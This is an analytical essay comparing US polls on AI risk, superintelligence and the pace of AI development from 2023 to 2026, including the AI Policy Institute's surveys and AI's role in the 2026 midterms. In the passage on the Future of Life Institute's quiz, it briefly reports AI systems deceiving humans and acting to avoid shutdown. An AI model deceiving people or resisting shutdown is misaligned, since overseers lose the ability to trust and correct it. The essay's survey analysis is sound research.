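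The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) announced that three in four likely voters supported the accord, including 88% of Republicans, 72% of independents and 60% of Democrats. AIPI's summary gives no question wording, field dates or sample size, so it is unclear how much respondents were told about the accord. It is also unclear what they would have preferred. In June, 65% of voters had favored required government review of AI models and 22% voluntary review. Voters who favored required review could easily support a voluntary pledge as better than nothing while still wanting a law.

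The 28-point gap between the parties is much wider than any in the June survey, where Republicans and Democrats were two points apart on a formal safety review and eight points apart on required review. AIPI's summary describes the accord as a pledge signed by President Trump. If the survey question also named him, that probably caused much of the gap. The pledge's voluntary nature is a less likely cause, since Republicans were only five points more favorable than Democrats to voluntary review in June.

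In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters from two weeks before the signing, 40% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats approved of Trump's handling of AI policy. Another 42% of Republicans weren't sure, so many of the 88% who later supported the accord had probably held no firm view of the president's approach. The parties were much closer on whether to put safety or innovation first, with 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans choosing safety.

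Partisanship can't fully explain the results, though. Most Democrats supported an agreement signed by Trump, even though 86% of them disapproved of his AI policy. In the October poll covered by Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 67% of all adults also disapproved, so many people must like the agreement and dislike Trump's record on AI.

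Party positions on AI may also depend on who is in office. In the May survey, when Joe Biden was president, 76% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats agreed that stopping or significantly slowing AI would be good. By June 2026, under Trump, Democrats were more supportive of a temporary ban than Republicans. The questions differ and the party samples are small, so this comparison is only suggestive. AIPI could test the effect directly by naming Trump to only half of its respondents.

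## What other pollsters find, and how much the issue weighs with voters

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities showed 2,407 American adults the exact text of the extinction statement; 59% agreed with it, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral (Rethink Priorities, 2023). Asking whether people supported the statement, rather than agreed with it, gave a similar result, with 58% in support and 22% opposed. On the agreement question, agreement led disagreement by 33 points, compared with 59 points in AIPI's poll a month later (70% to 11%).

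Some of that difference probably comes from who answered. Rethink Priorities recruited people from Prolific, an opt-in pool, and adjusted the results to represent all adults. AIPI surveyed voters, who are older on average than adults overall. Rethink Priorities estimated that disagreement was highest among people aged 18 to 24. It also randomized whether agreement or disagreement came first on the scale.

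In a follow-up survey, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers. Of the 31% who disagreed with the statement this time, 36% said other priorities mattered more, often naming climate change. Another 23% said AI would not cause extinction, 22% said it was not a threat yet, and 9% said humans would stay in control of it. Many objected to comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, so the comparison reduced support for the statement somewhat. Only about 7% of the whole sample disagreed and wrote that AI would not cause extinction, though others may have thought so without writing it.

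The two pollsters' results were closer on a pause in AI research. An earlier Rethink Priorities (2023) poll, from April, gave brief arguments from both sides and found 51% in favor and 25% against. When AIPI asked about a legally enforced pause, 49% were in favor and 25% against.

### How many people fear extinction

AIPI's 76% looks high compared with a result from YouGov, the company that fielded AIPI's poll. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat).

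Much of the 30-point gap may come from one missing answer option. AIPI's scale went from "somewhat" concerned straight to "not at all". YouGov later asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and included "not very concerned", which 26% chose. Another 19% were not at all concerned, almost the same as AIPI's 18%. If 26% of AIPI's respondents had also chosen "not very concerned", and all of them would otherwise have answered "somewhat", the 76% would have fallen to about 50%. The comparison is rough because the questions differ in subject and date. AIPI's question was also about a threat that AI could eventually pose, which is easier to be concerned about than the end of the human race.

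Even with a balanced scale, "concerned" is vague. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people answering YouGov's question might be rating how likely extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. In its April poll, it asked about likelihood and worry separately. Nine percent of respondents thought AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. YouGov had found that 44% considered extinction from AI very or somewhat likely, but its question set no time limit.

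Concern seems to have been much higher by September 2026. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Another 14% were "not so concerned" and 11% not concerned at all. This is the best support for AIPI's 76% from a pollster that does not campaign on AI. The scale was balanced, and the sample was probably random, since Quinnipiac's live interviewers called randomly generated phone numbers for its July 2026 poll (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). But "could potentially threaten" is softer than YouGov's wording, so the rise from YouGov's 46% to Quinnipiac's 73% exaggerates the change in opinion by an unknown amount.

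Public First, a London-based polling firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for the news outlet Politico from September 13 to 15. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% considered it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Landymore's headline overstates the result, since someone who sees a moderate risk is not necessarily terrified.

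These polls followed unusually alarming news. Landymore describes an Anthropic researcher resigning and accusing the company of gambling with people's lives, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, calling on AI companies to slow down together. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a survey from the following week. The September polls may therefore have caught a peak in concern, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they all followed the same warnings. Jain's *NEW POLL* (2026) reports a lower number from before the warnings. In May and June, 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed by the magazine The Argument thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction.

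### Superintelligence and the pace of development

Other pollsters have defined superintelligence more carefully than AIPI did. The political consulting firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute from September 29 to October 5, 2025. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% said nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

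The 64% is close to the 63% who told AIPI in 2023 that regulation should prevent superintelligence, but it combines two different views. In the full results, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30% chose "never", and the other 34% or so would accept superhuman AI once it was safe. AIPI didn't offer respondents that choice, so some of its 63% may also have wanted a delay rather than a permanent ban.

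The firm asked a simpler question about a year later. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. A majority thus still opposed building superintelligence when the pollsters said what it means, though 58% is lower than the 82% in AIPI's June 2026 poll who agreed that companies should first show they can control such systems.

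The Future of Life Institute's survey also included a quiz about current AI. Among high scorers, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. This suggests that people who know more about AI are warier of it, but the quiz gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so people who believed AI was dangerous would have scored higher for that reason alone. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open than most to unrestricted development.

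Support for halting AI development depends on which alternatives a poll offers, as it did when AIPI asked people to choose between standards and a ban. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% supported an immediate pause when asked about it alone. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause and 31% wanted to continue because of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. The polls differ in date and wording, but the pattern fits CBS News's finding that Americans want AI development slowed rather than stopped.

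From September 24 to 28, 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked 2,140 adults from a randomly drawn panel about the current pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. AIPI's 83% for "slower" in May 2024 looks inflated by comparison, because AIPI didn't let people say that the pace was about right.

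About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers, much as they did to AIPI's control statements. They differed more on the pace of AI, which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said was too fast. In the YouGov survey from the same month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. AIPI is therefore right that the parties share a goal, but Democrats see considerably more danger.

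The table groups the polls by how pollsters found respondents. It adds *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, and *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a survey for the campaign group Demand Progress.

| Sponsor and date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Random samples** | | |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults, online panel | 68% say government does too little to regulate AI, 8% too much |
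| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults, panel, online and phone | 64% say AI is developing too fast |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults, probably by phone | 86% support independent safety standards even if they slow AI, 9% oppose |
| **Opt-in or unclear, no AI campaign** | | |
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | 2,407 adults, Prolific | 59% agree with the extinction statement |
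| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | 27% think extinction from AI is likely |
| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | 63% see at least a moderate risk to humanity |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | 58% oppose building superintelligent AI |
| **Opt-in or unclear, advocates** | | |
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | 2,000 adults, online | 63% say people could soon use AI in dangerous ways |
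| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults, text message and panel | 64% want no superhuman AI until proven safe, or ever |

The middle group isn't strictly neutral. AI Impacts, which calls AIPI a "pro-caution advocacy organization", warns that Rethink Priorities and Public First may have agendas too. Bryson Gillette says it selected all the Future of Life Institute's respondents at random, but a random sample from a panel represents the public only if the panel itself is representative.

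Majorities for caution nevertheless appear in all three groups, and Quinnipiac found the highest figure. Its question about safety standards mentioned the drawback of slower development, which AIPI's most popular statements left out. Opt-in panels and advocates' wording may have raised AIPI's percentages, but they can't be the main reason polls find that most Americans favor tighter control of AI.

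### Broad agreement and weak concern

Skeptics can accept all of these majorities and still doubt that people care much about the issue. The best-documented versions of this argument, from Rethink Priorities and AI Impacts, concern AI polling in general rather than AIPI's risk figures. In April 2023, only 4% of adults told Rethink Priorities that AI was the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. In the same poll, 72% worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. The figure was still 68% in June, after the extinction statement had made headlines.

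In September 2023, AI Impacts, citing Gallup, reported that less than 1% of people considered AI the most important political issue. AIPI also acknowledged at its launch that the issue had low salience. This is consistent with its 76% figure, since people can be concerned about extinction when a pollster brings it up but rarely think about it otherwise.

Three years later, The Argument asked each voter about both extinction and their priorities. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely and did not name AI, only about 2% thought it was likely and named AI. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, slightly more than the 5% or so of other voters who named AI.

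Jain, The Argument's director of political data, suggests that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and compares it to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. Another explanation is that many of these voters don't really believe what they told the pollster. The headline of Jain's piece, that these voters "don't care", goes too far. In a top-two question, AI competes with the cost of living, and a voter may reasonably leave out a problem that no candidate seems able to solve. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

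Respondents may also have different things in mind when asked about AI. According to AI Impacts, people asked in 2023 thought of robots, chatbots, tools that write text, and virtual assistants. They worried most about misinformation, job losses and surveillance, and less about losing control of AI. The way a poll describes AI can also affect the answers. Monmouth University called AI "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of its respondents expected more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's phrase made people imagine hostile machines, but it had also offered more answer choices than Monmouth, so the description can't account for the whole gap.

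Some of this confusion remained in 2026. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Much of the concern about human survival may therefore be about terrorists, governments or criminals using powerful AI, whereas the case for preventing superintelligence rests mostly on the risk of losing control of AI.

General attitudes to AI are fairly stable. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in early 2026 and again about four months later. Their answers about AI's expected impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two interviews, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same positions relative to one another. The correlation for how often people said they used AI was 0.66, so their opinions were nearly as consistent as their reports of their own behavior.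 Annenberg did not ask about extinction, and views on that are probably less settled.

### The 2026 midterms

AI became a much more prominent issue in the congressional elections of November 2026. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. In October, Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough.

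The 56% is hard to compare with The Argument's 6%. The exit poll combined AI with data centers and, at least as Gage reports it, did not make voters weigh the subject against others. A voter who was angry about a nearby data center would count toward the 56% without having thought about extinction. AI still ranks far down the list when voters have to choose among issues. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in July what voters most wanted candidates to discuss, economic issues led by a wide margin. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) covered some 80,000 voters, according to PBS News. About four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

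Campaign results are also hard to interpret. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, lost their races. But Republicans lost heavily almost everywhere, so many of these candidates would probably have lost anyway. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

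The clearest evidence that the issue moved votes concerns data centers. Gage counts 41 local ballot measures on them, 40 of which went against the industry. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centers with helping to shape key races. Winners raised the issue on election night, and *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Sherrod Brown, the new senator from Ohio: "I do not work for data centers." CBS News (2026) found in its exit poll that Ohio voters who opposed data centers in their community favored Brown. That doesn't prove the issue won them over, because Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers (69% compared with 54% of Republicans in Annenberg's summer survey).

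Opposition to data centers also does not seem to stem from fear of AI. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share of adults who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change that could be due to chance.
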